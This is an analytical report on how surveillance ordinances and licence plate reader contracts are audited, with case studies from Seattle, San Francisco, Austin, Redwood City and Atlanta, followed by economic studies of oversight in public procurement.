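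The four failures out of six varied a lot in seriousness, so the count makes the result sound worse than it was. On data sharing, the department's main failing was that the city's website carried an old version of the impact report. On use, however, the department had been adding AI to the cameras since 2022 without updating the impact report. One supplier's software counted and classified vehicles, and another's also counted pedestrians and saved 15-second clips of near misses. The auditors considered this a material change that needed the council's approval, and the department agreed. Because the AI came in through pilot projects, some paid for with federal grants, no new purchase of cameras had prompted anyone to go back to the council. AI has reached other agencies in a similar way, through software updates.

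The auditors also could not fully establish who had used the cameras. The department had no access logs for January to July 2024, which it attributed to a software upgrade. State rules require it to keep such logs for six years. In the surviving logs, the auditors found 96 log-ins by an account called "user" and ten by an unknown account on a computer that was not on the authorised list. All of these log-ins may have been legitimate, but nobody could say who had made them. The department also kept three of seven recordings past its ten-day limit, one of them for 20 working days.

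The same report shows that a department can say it has followed an audit recommendation when it has not. In 2021 the City Auditor recommended that the department record its reasons for the location of each new camera, because the city needs this to judge whether it watches some neighbourhoods more than others. In 2022 the department reported that it had done so, but it had added a section to its policy and never used it. The auditors also marked a 2021 cybersecurity recommendation as implemented after the department described its regular meetings with security experts, but in 2025 they found significant security problems.

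In both cases, a department vouched for itself to an auditor. The Seattle Office of City Auditor reports that departments have implemented 72% of the 948 recommendations it has tracked since 2007, but it may have counted some of them as implemented based on similar assurances. In its reply to the traffic camera audit, the department said it planned to carry out seven of the eight recommendations by the end of March 2026. It gave no date for the eighth, which was to update the impact report to cover AI and to track the AI pilots.

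No resident had complained about the breaches the auditors found. The city received 12 inquiries about the traffic cameras in 2024. Most were requests for footage or reports of a broken camera, and none concerned privacy. The lack of complaints is what one would expect if people cannot see how a department handles its recordings and logs.

#### What the police inspector general checked

Seattle's Office of Inspector General sorts police technologies by risk, roughly as San Francisco's auditors recommended. It fully tests compliance for new or riskier technologies. For the rest, its *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024* (2025) relied on a survey of police experts and on internal police data. The 21-page review covered ten technologies. The office did not verify what the police told it, although the answers matched earlier findings.

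Sorting by risk saves effort, but the lower-risk tier included plate readers on patrol cars. An earlier review had found that about 37% of plate database searches in 2023 lacked documentation that police policy required, such as a case number and a reason. The inspector general found no evidence that these searches had harmed anyone's civil liberties, but this is only mildly reassuring because the missing reasons are the first evidence one would check for such harm. Meanwhile, the police expanded plate readers from 11 patrol cars to the whole fleet, and the inspector general planned a closer look at the new system.

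Several recommendations from earlier reviews were also still open in January 2025. Four of them asked the police for a way to track when they share data from covert cameras, hidden audio recorders, phone extraction tools or vehicle trackers with outside organisations. The police had bought software that would log sharing from the phone tools.

The yearly reviews have not always come out every year, either. *OIG Reports*, the Seattle Office of Inspector General's list of its publications, includes a November 2020 letter warning of systemic risks to compliance with the surveillance law. The next surveillance review on the list is from April 2023 and covers 2021. Since then, the office has published these reviews in batches several times a year.

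### Seattle's Real Time Crime Center

The police opened a Real Time Crime Center in 2025. Its analysts watch live camera feeds, review recordings and pass information to officers answering emergency calls. The software, Fusus, comes from the Taser maker Axon. It can search video for objects and clothing colours, but when police tested it by searching for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt, it returned a pigeon.

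The council approved the cameras and the software in October 2024, against the advice of the city's surveillance working group. Eleven months later it voted 7–2 to extend the cameras to three more areas and add the traffic cameras. City of Seattle records list the expansion as a "material update", a process that does not repeat the full first review. By October 2026 more than 1,300 cameras were connected to the center or registered with it, according to KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026). Many belong to private owners who have agreed to share footage.

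Two Seattle city reviews came out at about the same time. Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, reports that they found traffic cameras streaming to the center without authorisation, federal access to traffic camera data, and no proper requirements for the private cameras. *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), on the activist news site Through the Static, quotes at length from the inspector general's report, which examined the 2025 activity logs and found no sign that analysts had shared data improperly.

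The same report found that analysts could open any camera without entering a case number or a reason. Police policy forbids them to watch people proactively, but the inspector general wrote that the police had no way "to prevent, control or audit improper use". Seattle Police Department's *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)* states that the center logs all activity and that auditors can review it. However, a log can show that an analyst watched a street corner for twenty minutes at 2 a.m. without showing whether she was following a robbery suspect or someone she knew personally. The inspector general recommended making analysts enter a reason, with a deadline of October 16, 2026.

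#### The outside audit

Katie Wilson, who became mayor after the council's vote, paused most of the expansion in March 2026 and commissioned an audit of privacy and data governance. She chose the Policing Project at New York University's law school to conduct it for about $500,000, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras* (2026). That is about a seventh of what Seattle spent on the police cameras in 2025, and most cities would struggle to pay it.

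The auditors had some links to the people they were auditing. PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) reports that Axon funded the group's work on the company's AI ethics board from 2019 to 2022. The group gave up that work after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, which suggests it was willing to oppose the company. Seattle's police chief sat on the group's advisory board until he resigned that March.

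The audit, published on November 9, 2026, made 19 recommendations and took no position on whether the city should expand its Real Time Crime Center. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) describes several safeguards that existed only informally. Axon had committed to leave new surveillance features off by default, but neither the law nor the police manual included that commitment, so it could change at any time. The police said they deleted footage after five days unless an investigation needed it. No written policy required this, so they could have extended the period to 30 days without changing any rule.

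Other safeguards were in writing but too loose to have much effect. Official policy allowed police to use the center for "serious and violent" crimes, but the auditors found that police read this to include "misdemeanors of all kinds". Police kept footage saved as evidence indefinitely, and the auditors wanted it deleted once it was no longer needed. Anyone can request this footage as a public record without giving a name or a reason, and a federal agency could subpoena it.

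These are mostly failures at the first enforcement step, in a city whose council had already voted twice on the system. Axon's promise is the most revealing example. Seattle's law requires a vote before any material change in what a technology can do. If Axon switched on a new kind of video search in an update, the police could be in breach without having bought or decided anything. The ordinance binds only the city, so the city could hold Axon to its promise only if it were in the company's contract.

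#### The mayor's response

Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead, with some of the audit's recommendations as requirements. These left out the auditors' most ambitious proposal, which was to make police get a warrant, except in emergencies, before going back through footage to trace a person's movements. Barnett's *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle The Safest* (2026) reports that Wilson replied that the police don't use the center this way, and that a police spokesman agreed. But the audit had described analysts doing so. Logs that recorded a reason for each search might have settled the disagreement.

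The mayor also promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if the city received a law enforcement request it could not legally refuse. This remedy is unusually specific, and because police would lose use of the cameras, it gives them a reason to keep as little footage as possible. A shutdown would not by itself remove the clips already on Axon's servers.

KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reports that the city would spend several months working through the recommendations, including those on how long to keep video and who can see it. The mayor therefore approved the expansion before settling the conditions. She had the most leverage while the new cameras were off, and she will have less as detectives start to rely on them. Sundberg's *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (2026) reports that civil rights groups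 called the decision a betrayal of her campaign promises. Katie Kinsey, the Policing Project's chief of staff, was fairly optimistic when the audit came out, partly because the mayor's office had asked for it. Leaders have more reason to act on an audit they commissioned than on one they never wanted.

### What the reviews produced, and what they cost

Defenders of surveillance ordinances can point to several gains. San Francisco had no public list of its surveillance technologies before 2019. It now has one, plus dozens of policies that the Board has enacted as law. The auditors could count the 31 technologies without a policy only because the ordinance had made departments list what they owned. In Seattle, Bland and Thakorlal could test a specific promise to delete recordings within ten days, and the department started to fix some of the faults they found, including the missing logs.

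The reviews also changed some conduct, though it is difficult to say how much. The Seattle police now route requests for plate data from outside law enforcement through their legal unit, after the inspector general's first review found no central method for handling them. A Washington State law passed in March 2026 led to a bigger change by setting clear limits on plate readers. Within a few weeks, the Seattle police had switched theirs off and then purged the database, which years of reviews had not attempted to bring about.

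Police and their supporters object that the process takes too much time for what it achieves. Proposition E was meant to cut administrative work so that officers could use technology more efficiently, and the Controller's auditors agreed that the surveillance ordinance was burdensome. Even for a device that counts visitors, a department might have to write an impact report, get a draft policy through COIT and the Board, and then report every year. In Seattle, Wilson said she was especially persuaded by the argument that the police are short-staffed and need the help of cameras.

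This complaint is fair about low-risk tools, but it does not justify the exemptions San Francisco's voters chose. Proposition E ended the review for cameras, drones and facial recognition, where the public has the most at stake, but kept it for the park counter. Most of the burden also comes before approval, when departments draft documents and wait for votes. An auditor could read a sample of a system's logs once a year and take up hardly any of officers' time, but San Francisco assigned one employee to the whole ordinance.

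### What a compliance audit cannot see

An audit under these laws starts from a list of technologies, so it misses whatever is not on the list. Seattle's privacy office received 69 requests for review in the last quarter of 2025, judged two technologies to be surveillance, and found both exempt, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report*. In 2024 the city decided that technologies at its fire department and its electric utility did not meet the definition of surveillance. The City Auditor then stopped reviewing them and closed its open recommendations. These decisions may all have been correct, but compliance auditors don't review them. Journalists and activists have also reported police cameras in Seattle that were missing from the published count.

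Some uses leave no record for auditors to check. The Seattle traffic department's missing logs are one example. FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) reports another, which the Policing Project's auditors found in the crime center, where the system did not log some AI searches. San Francisco's auditors read policies, reports and court cases and interviewed staff, but did not examine the search records of any technology. They could tell whether the police had a policy for plate readers, but not whether officers, or outside agencies searching the same data, had followed it.

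Auditors also lose track of data once it leaves the department. Seattle's inspector general could check what analysts sent out of the crime center, but detectives may pass the evidence on as a case proceeds. Copies on a supplier's servers are even harder to follow. Community Not Cameras, a coalition that opposes the system, quoted the inspector general's finding that the city still needed to understand Axon's data-sharing policies for license plate data. The city's auditors can question any city employee, but their access to Axon depends on the contract.

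A department can also comply fully with a bad policy. Police who use the crime center for minor offences are following their own reading of "serious and violent", so an auditor who accepts that reading will find no breach. The Policing Project went further than a normal compliance review because the mayor had also asked it to judge the rules themselves.

Compliance has little to do with whether the technology works, which the yearly reports were supposed to show. The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) examined 220,000 emergency responses and found that officers were three times more likely to arrest someone when the center's analysts helped. The auditors noted that the police count any action by an analyst as help, even opening a camera that showed nothing useful. Analysts may also join the calls where an arrest was already more likely, such as those with a fresh description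 of a suspect. Barry Friedman, the law professor who founded the Policing Project, said that measuring the effect takes social scientists and a proper control group. Seattle has hired researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to try to measure it.

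## What the search logs of licence plate readers show

San Francisco's auditors did not examine any search records, but licence plate reader software automatically stores who looked up a plate, when, and what reason they gave. It logs the search whether or not anyone wants to disclose it, whereas a department chooses what to tell its council in an annual report, often months later. Since 2025, reporters, campaigners and some police departments have used these logs to find breaches that nobody had made public.

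Most of the evidence concerns Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose readers an estimated 7,000 US law enforcement agencies use.

### Two logs, and what they leave out

Flock keeps two logs for each department. The "organization audit" lists searches by the department's own officers. The "network audit" lists searches by outside agencies that included the department's cameras, according to a story about Palo Alto in The Almanac, a Silicon Valley newspaper. The network log is usually far longer. Police in nearby Redwood City made almost 380 searches in one month of 2026 (The Almanac, 2026). At that rate they would make about 14,000 in three years, but their log for roughly that period holds more than 10 million records. A department that reviews only its own officers' searches may be seeing well under 1% of the searches of its data.

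Logs have gaps too. An officer looking up an ex-girlfriend can enter "stolen vehicle" as the reason, and the log may not show whether a search returned any pictures. *Data update* (2026), published by the activist site Have I Been Flocked, examined twelve monthly files exported from Dunwoody, Georgia, and found that five had exactly 2,097,151 rows. That almost certainly means the export hit a limit and left out the remaining rows.

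### When a condition becomes a setting

California restricted the sharing of plate data in 2015, and the state's attorney general reads the law as barring police from sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. In a shared database, compliance depends on which agencies can search each department's cameras. A department can admit other agencies individually, or it can use a "statewide lookup" that lets agencies across California search its cameras. The statewide option relies on the supplier to keep a correct list of California agencies.

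Unlike a written promise, a correct setting applies to every search without anyone having to remember it. But a setting can change without the signatures that a contract amendment needs. *ALPR Data Searches*, a San Francisco Police Department bulletin to officers, states that the platforms they use "are disabled from sharing" with federal or out-of-state agencies. This is true only while the settings are correct, and an officer reading the bulletin has no way to tell whether they are.

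Several federal agencies searched data from the first Flock camera in Mountain View, another Silicon Valley city, between August and November 2024. *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (Hassan, 2026) reports the city's claim that Flock had turned on a nationwide search setting without police permission. Statewide lookup had also been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 California agencies used it to make about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to a memo by Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026). Palo Alto's police chief said his department learned of the nationwide feature in December 2025, fourteen months after Flock had switched it off there.

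The problem extended beyond two cities. *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, by Secure Justice, the group that sued San Francisco's police over missing policies, reviewed records from ten Northern California agencies in November 2026. Out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the data of nine. The tenth, Napa, produced one month of logs, although Secure Justice had asked for three years. Outsiders barred by state law made 34.6% of all outside searches in Rohnert Park but only 0.0013% in Grass Valley, whose logs were incomplete. All ten agencies were under the same law and used the same supplier, so the difference probably has more to do with settings and who was paying attention. Secure Justice campaigns against these systems, but it was right to compare shares instead of adding up totals, because one search across the network appears in the log of every agency it touches.

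### Austin: a contract that did not match the resolution

Austin's council authorised a one-year trial of plate readers in 2022, and the cameras went up in March 2024. The council's resolution required police to delete the data after seven days and allowed sharing only in narrow circumstances. It also barred police from using the data to investigate immigration status, reproductive care or protest. The council ordered the city's auditor to check the program before the trial ended.

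The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) found that the police had mostly kept to these limits. The auditors read all 286 forms that officers had filled in for stops based on a plate alert and found no unjustified stops. Police shared data with other agencies only after those agencies had completed a form and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The police had granted three requests, about human trafficking, a stolen vehicle and arson, though Austin Monitor reports that an assistant chief told council members there had been eight. Other agencies had asked for data but given up, probably because of the paperwork and the seven-day limit.

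Section 4.4 of Flock's contract, however, gave the company a perpetual licence to use "Aggregated Data" for purposes that included crime prevention, and to disclose the city's data to law enforcement for investigations. The contract required Flock to remove personal identifying information from whatever it kept, but did not define that term. The auditors concluded that the company could keep parts of the scan data past seven days, and that other police forces could then obtain them. They found no case of this happening. City lawyers said they had raised concerns about the wording during contract review.

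Austin failed at the first enforcement step. The council's rule bound the police, who largely followed it, but the company holding the data had signed different terms. The hypothetical city with fifty cameras made the same mistake.

The finding of no misuse also rests on incomplete records. The Austin Chronicle obtained an email in which the police acknowledged that, in two quarters of the trial, more than 20% of searches had neither a case number nor the clear reason the resolution required. Many of those searches were probably ordinary police work by officers in a hurry, but an auditor cannot confirm that. The police responded by making the reason field compulsory in April 2025 and asking Flock to do the same for case numbers. Building the condition into the software helped, because officers can ignore a policy more easily than a compulsory field.

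Because of the seven-day limit, the auditors had only an estimate of the total number of scans, published as 75 million. Police understood from Flock that it would keep the anonymised scan records for 30 days, but the company deleted them after seven, before staff had saved copies. A city that wants quick deletion has to decide beforehand what evidence to keep for auditors.

### San Francisco: a search on someone else's behalf

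In May 2026, a routine compliance audit by San Francisco's police found a breach that the sharing settings could not have prevented. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which pools information for police forces, had searched the city's plate data on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. Police reported 299 improper inquiries over about a year, according to a statement quoted in KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The department said these made up 0.005% of all inquiries, which implies a total of around six million.

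Flock denied that federal agencies had accessed the system directly, and the police account supports this. The intelligence center is a Californian body, so a setting that admits only Californian agencies would let it in. The software could check who was searching but not on whose behalf. Police said that none of the inquiries mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was not among the agencies, but they could not say what those agencies had received. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) gives the explanation as "We don't know what was actually disseminated."

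The rule was clear, someone was assigned to check it, and the findings reached the chief, Derrick Lew, who told the police commission on June 17. The police also cut off the center and its federally funded partner network as a remedy. The weak point was the third step, information, because the log recorded the searches but not their results. The checking was also slow, since the searches had gone on for about a year.

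Even so, this was a large improvement on an earlier breach. Out-of-state agencies accessed the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, according to Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros (2026) in *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*. The *San Francisco Standard*, a news site, uncovered that breach, and its reporters found at least 19 searches marked as related to immigration enforcement, according to EFF, the digital rights group. The second step had failed in that case, since the breach continued until outsiders read the log.

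### Redwood City: checking the wrong settings

Reporters at the *Redwood City Pulse* reviewed hundreds of thousands of log entries and, on May 6, 2026, asked Police Chief Kristina Bell about several that looked improper. Bell defended each one. The next day she told them the city had seen no evidence of unauthorised access, and she was still saying so in June (Redwood City Pulse, 2026).

Bell had meanwhile ordered a review of the whole log. Staff built their own tool to analyse 10,192,450 records going back to April 2023 and found 99 unauthorised searches. Of these, 96 occurred because Flock had wrongly classed some agencies as Californian, which the company blamed on a "backend caching error" in 64 cases. Flock employees ran the other three to demonstrate the product, without the department's permission. Bell disclosed the findings to a residents' advisory committee on August 12.

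Ninety-nine searches in ten million is about one in 100,000. The most important question about the breach is whether any of them returned a picture, and nobody has shown that one did. Flock thinks it "highly unlikely", but Bell told the committee that this was the vendor's assessment of its own system and that the city could not verify it independently.

The failure here was at the second step. The department's staff had been confirming that the city's own settings were right, but the error was in Flock's. Bell called this the "wrong approach". A department can avoid it by comparing the log with a list of the agencies it meant to admit, which is roughly what the new tool did.

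### Atlanta: a low rate, and whose searches it covers

Atlanta's mayor, Andre Dickens, ordered an audit of the city's police after dozens of Georgia officers had lost their jobs or been arrested over alleged personal use of Flock. Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that the department reviewed 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for investigation. The city emphasised that a flag did not mean an officer had broken a rule.

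95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reports that 99.93% of searches were within policy, but an unflagged search is only one that did not look suspicious. The audit took about a month, and spending even one minute on each search would have taken more than 1,900 hours, so it is unlikely anyone compared them all with case files. An officer who looked up a neighbour under a real case number would probably not have been flagged.

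If the reviewers caught only one misuse in ten and all their flags were correct, there would be about 790 improper searches, under 0.7% of the total. Flagrant abuse therefore seems to be a small share of what Atlanta's officers do with the system. It can still do serious harm, because misuse tends to come in clusters. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that keeps a database of such cases, lists a sheriff's lieutenant in South Carolina who lost his job after allegedly running 62 unauthorised searches on his spouse and other people he knew.

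The audit seems to have covered only the department's own searches, not those by outside agencies, since Abusaid describes it as a review of police officers' use of the tool. WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that Columbus, Ohio, looked at searches across the system and found more than 15,000 related to immigration among almost 20 million. That is also just under 0.08%, but about 190 times as many searches as Atlanta flagged. A review of Atlanta's network log might find few violations, because immigration searches are not necessarily breaches and the city's rules allow sharing with other forces for law enforcement purposes, but it would at least show what the city's cameras are used for.

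Atlanta's police department has a mixed record of checking its own search log. In 2025, reporters asked it about searches with the reasons "ERO assist" (ERO is ICE's deportation branch) and "track alien", and it replied that it had looked and found none. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) describes the searches that the log did contain, from March of that year. The reporters had got one of the two phrases wrong, which may explain part of the department's answer.

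Atlanta's written rules are now strict. Atlanta Police Department's *License Plate Recognition (LPR) Systems* (2026), a policy in force since August 7, requires an accurate reason and a valid case number for every search, and it has required weekly audits since November 17. The last step, investigating flagged searches, is still in doubt. In September the police chief expected to finish the investigation within 60 days, and on November 18 the department again expected to finish within 60 days.

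### What Flock has changed

Flock acknowledged in March 2026 that some Californian networks had been "inadvertently accessible" to out-of-state agencies. It accepted full accountability and said its earlier logging was, in some cases, too limited to identify the cause. It has since added settings, fuller logging and standard controls on sharing.

In April, Flock launched a set of compliance products, including a tool that alerts an agency to searches that are unusual for it (Georgia CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). AJC (2026) reports that the tool led to internal investigations in Georgia and, in some cases, criminal charges. However, it is meant to detect misconduct by Flock's customers and would not necessarily have caught Flock's own errors in Redwood City.

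Further changes in August let customers choose which types of offence outside agencies may search their data for, so a city could allow homicide and arson and block immigration enforcement. The system will also automatically flag emergency overrides for review. Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought the changes still left room for abuse. One gap is that the outside officer presumably selects the offence and could falsely choose a permitted one. The filters also run in the same software that misclassified the agencies. They are worth having, but a city still needs someone to read the network log.

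### Cities that ended their contracts

According to TechSpot, Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, four times the July figure. Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports a lower count from the Institute for Justice, at more than 100 jurisdictions, even though that count also covers other plate reader suppliers. Both organisations campaign against this kind of surveillance, and the pages that report their counts do not explain the difference. Even the higher count is only about 3% of Flock's estimated 7,000 law enforcement customers. The departures continued in the autumn, when San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut the cameras off, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

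Contract theory predicts that buyers rarely terminate systems they depend on, but many cities have dropped their licence plate readers, partly because these systems are easy to leave. Cities buy the cameras as a service, often on a trial or a fixed term. Monroe County, Indiana, cancelled more than a year early and agreed to spend $3,000 on removing its six cameras, according to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. A city that doesn't want a replacement has no data to move and no new system to learn. Many could let the contract run out instead of terminating it.

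| Place | What prompted the decision | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | The city audit, then dozens of opponents at City Hall | The city manager withdrew the vote to continue the trial, June 2025 |
| Mountain View | A police audit, press coverage and a records request | The chief switched off the cameras and the council terminated, February 2026 |
| Los Angeles | An audit of cars wrongly flagged as stolen | The police let the contract expire, July 2026 |
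| Sumpter Township, Michigan | Residents' feedback | The police ended a free trial, August 2026 |
| Redwood City | Reporters' questions, then the log review | The city declined automatic renewal and invited new bids |

A Columbus deputy chief said that removing licence plate readers would mean solving fewer crimes. Atlanta's chief said that plate searches were connected to 62.2% of the city's homicides in 2026, though "connected to" does not mean the searches solved them. In many places, however, the final decision belonged to elected councils, who answer to residents and do not investigate crimes themselves. Usually, the department that would bear the disruption of ending a contract also decides whether to end it. San Francisco's police were unlikely to end their contract despite two breaches.

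Most of these departures were not responses to a proven breach. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) traces a round of cancellations early in 2026 to public anger over a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. The advertisement did not feature Flock's technology. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* attributes the August surge to community protests and reports of police abuse. A supplier that loses customers because of an advertisement learns little about which contract terms it must keep.

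Routine checks did find problems in some places. Mountain View's police found the federal access through their own audit, although reporters were asking questions at the same time. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had improperly investigated 161 people over two months because the readers had flagged their cars as stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. More often, outsiders applied the pressure, using the logs as evidence. This "fire alarm" oversight, as McCubbins and Schwartz called it, would not have worked if reporters and campaigners had been unable to request the records.

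Some cities have bargained instead. Dunwoody kept its cameras after negotiating over the contract, according to Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Redwood City's contract was due to expire on November 30, and its request for proposals, which was open to Flock, asked bidders to commit to safeguards on data sharing, auditing and vendor accountability.

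## Statistical studies of contract enforcement outside AI

Each licence plate case happened under only one contract, so nobody can say whether, for example, San Francisco's police would have caught the improper searches sooner under a stricter one. Economists who study ordinary government purchases can compare thousands of contracts that differ mainly in one respect, such as how slow the local courts are or how closely officials watch the supplier. Most of these contracts are for roads, buildings, power lines and routine services, and the researchers usually measure delays, extra costs or hiring.

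### Slow courts and late public works

In the early 2000s, Italian law required every public building contract to include a penalty for late work of 0.03% to 0.1% of the contract's value per day, up to 10% in total. The buyer deducted the penalty from the supplier's payment, and a supplier that objected had to sue to get the money back. Buyers could also waive the penalty, and the risk of a lawsuit gave them a reason to. During a lawsuit, the buyer had to pay lawyers and the public might be unable to use the building.

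Suppose a supplier finishes a €500,000 school late, the penalty is €250 a day, and there is a one in five chance that a court will wrongly side with the supplier. The buyer can then expect to keep €200 in court for each day of delay. If a lawsuit would cost the buyer €20,000, it should waive the penalty for any delay shorter than 100 days, and a supplier that knows this can finish 99 days late without paying a penalty. In general, the buyer should waive the penalty for delays shorter than *R* / ((1 − *q*)*p*) days, where *R* is the buyer's cost of a lawsuit, *q* is the chance of a wrong ruling and *p* is the daily penalty. If slower courts raise the buyer's cost to €30,000, the threshold rises to 150 days.

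Economists tested this idea on 40,521 public works contracts from 2000 to 2006. About 85% of the works finished late, and the average delay was 153 days. Civil trials took 889 days on average, but the figure ranged from 205 to 2,221 across provinces and years. Provinces with slow courts may have other problems that delay building work, so the economists compared each province with itself as its trials became longer or shorter. They then did the same for each buying authority.

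When trials took about 294 days longer than average, works finished roughly five to seven days later, which added 3% to 5% to the typical delay. This effect was small, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis let it taper off as trials became very long. It was larger for bigger contracts, and allowing for local corruption hardly changed it. A second method, which used the number of judges and court staff seven years earlier to predict trial length, estimated the effect at about 27 days, so its direction is better established than its size.

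The economists measured lateness, not whether buyers had charged the penalty, so it is an inference that buyers were giving in. Another finding supports it. Where trials were long, buyers held back a slightly larger share of the price until the work was finished, which gave them leverage that did not depend on a judge. A buyer of an AI system has the same leverage if it can withhold payment or suspend the system and can manage without it for a while.

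### The people in the buying office

Someone also has to notice the breach and use the remedy. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied whether more competent offices get better results from US federal contracts for services and works. Comparing offices directly could mislead, because a capable office may receive the hardest projects and look worse than it is, while an office with easy purchases may look more capable than it is.

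To solve this problem, the researchers used the deaths of certain types of employees. A death can change how competent an office is for reasons unrelated to the contracts it manages. If the contracts then go worse, the loss of competence is a likely cause. Economists call such an event an instrument, meaning something that shifts the suspected cause and should affect the outcome in no other way.

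More competence in an office led to shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Decarolis and colleagues describe the effects as economically important and think that cooperation within the office explains much of them. The study's weak point is its assumption that an employee's death affects contracts only by changing the office's competence. A death can also leave the office short-handed or grieving, which would slow its contracts even if the person who died had been mediocre at the job.

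Officials who buy AI say they lack technical experts, so the result suggests that hiring could help them as much as better contract clauses. But an office that is good at keeping suppliers on schedule may still have nobody who can tell whether an error rate is acceptable.

### When closer oversight made projects worse

The best evidence that oversight can backfire comes from *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* (Calvo, Cui and Serpa, 2018), which covers 262,857 US federal projects carried out by 54,739 contractors for 71 agencies. Procurement officers actively oversee a contractor's operations if officials expect the project to cost more than a cutoff set by federal rules, and waive most of the checks if they expect it to cost less. The cutoff was $100,000 until October 2010, when it rose to $150,000.

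Regression discontinuity compares projects just above the cutoff with projects just below it. Comparing all the projects on each side would prove little, because big projects run late for many reasons. A $149,000 repair and a $151,000 repair are nearly the same job, but only the second gets the full set of checks. If delays rise gradually with project size and then jump at the cutoff, the checks probably caused the jump. Regression discontinuity fails if officials can choose which side of the cutoff a project falls on. An officer who wanted to avoid paperwork could estimate a job at $149,000. If officers mostly did this for contractors they trusted, the projects left above the cutoff would have gone worse even without the checks.

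Closer oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%, according to *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*. Oversight did the most harm when the contractor was new to public projects, the work was labour-intensive, or the contract paid a fixed fee with performance incentives. It did the least harm, and sometimes helped, with experienced contractors, machine-intensive work, and contracts that paid for time and materials.

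This pattern has reasonable explanations. A new contractor has to learn how to fill in the forms, and on a labour-intensive job, filling them in often takes workers away from the job itself. Checks add less when a contractor earns more for good performance, because it already has a reason to do well. A contractor paid by the hour has a reason to take too long, so checking its hours is worthwhile. In an article by Haynes for McGill University, Serpa, one of the three researchers, says governments should fit oversight to the contractor and the contract, since "one size doesn't fit all".

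This is a serious objection to requiring every AI supplier to file more reports. The requirement would probably burden small firms that have never sold to a government the most, and it could slow the work without making anyone safer.

But the result does not show that checking a supplier after award is harmful. Crossing the cutoff triggers several rules at once: formal steps for inviting and comparing bids, certified cost data, production surveillance and progress reports. Some of these apply before anyone signs. The comparison cannot separate the rules' effects, so the early paperwork may account for much of the harm.

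Delay and cost also don't fully measure what checks are meant to achieve. If an inspector makes a contractor replace unsafe wiring, the project finishes later and costs more, which counts as a failure of oversight in the statistics. A bias test that delayed the launch of a benefit-screening system by a month would look just as bad. Finally, the comparison is most reliable for projects near the cutoff. Many AI contracts are much larger, and a monthly check that would burden a $150,000 job might be a minor cost for them.

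#### Who does the overseeing

The rise in the cutoff from $100,000 to $150,000 gave economists a second way to test the same question. Contracts between those two values lost their oversight on October 1, 2010, while smaller contracts had never had it and larger ones kept it. In *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018) compared the change in results for the middle group with the changes for the other two. They scored each contract by dividing the agreed time or cost by the actual time or cost, so a 100-day job that took 125 days would score 0.8.

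Without the government's oversight, scores improved by 7.2% for timeliness and 5.3% for cost, which supports Calvo and colleagues. But Giuffrida and Rovigatti found no significant effect in the more competent half of offices. They judged competence by an office's past results, so some of their "competent" offices may have had easy contracts. Their finding still agrees with the study of employee deaths, which used a different method. The two studies suggest that oversight does most harm where the people doing it are bad at it. Adding checking duties to an agency that cannot hire a data scientist could therefore produce forms that nobody can interpret.

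Monitoring sped up public works in Italy, where it was aimed at the buyer rather than the contractor. Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021) studied a regional law under which the regional government monitors "strategic" projects managed by local authorities, comparing projects on either side of the legal dividing lines. Because the regional government watched the local buyers while the works were under way, the monitoring probably took little of the contractors' time. It also addressed buyers' neglect of their own projects, which contractor reports do not. Seattle's inspector general and city auditor do a similar job when they check whether departments follow their own surveillance rules.

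#### A checker with money at stake

Until October 2010, construction contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 also needed a performance bond. The bond is a guarantee from an insurance company, called a surety, that the contractor will finish the job. If the contractor fails, the surety must get the work completed or, as a last resort, pay the government the value of the bond. The surety therefore examines a firm's finances and experience before issuing a bond, and charges more if it sees more risk. The price is mostly between 0.5% and 3% of the contract's value. Firms usually add it to their bids, so a risky firm is less likely to win. After the award, the surety has a legal right to information about the progress of the work.

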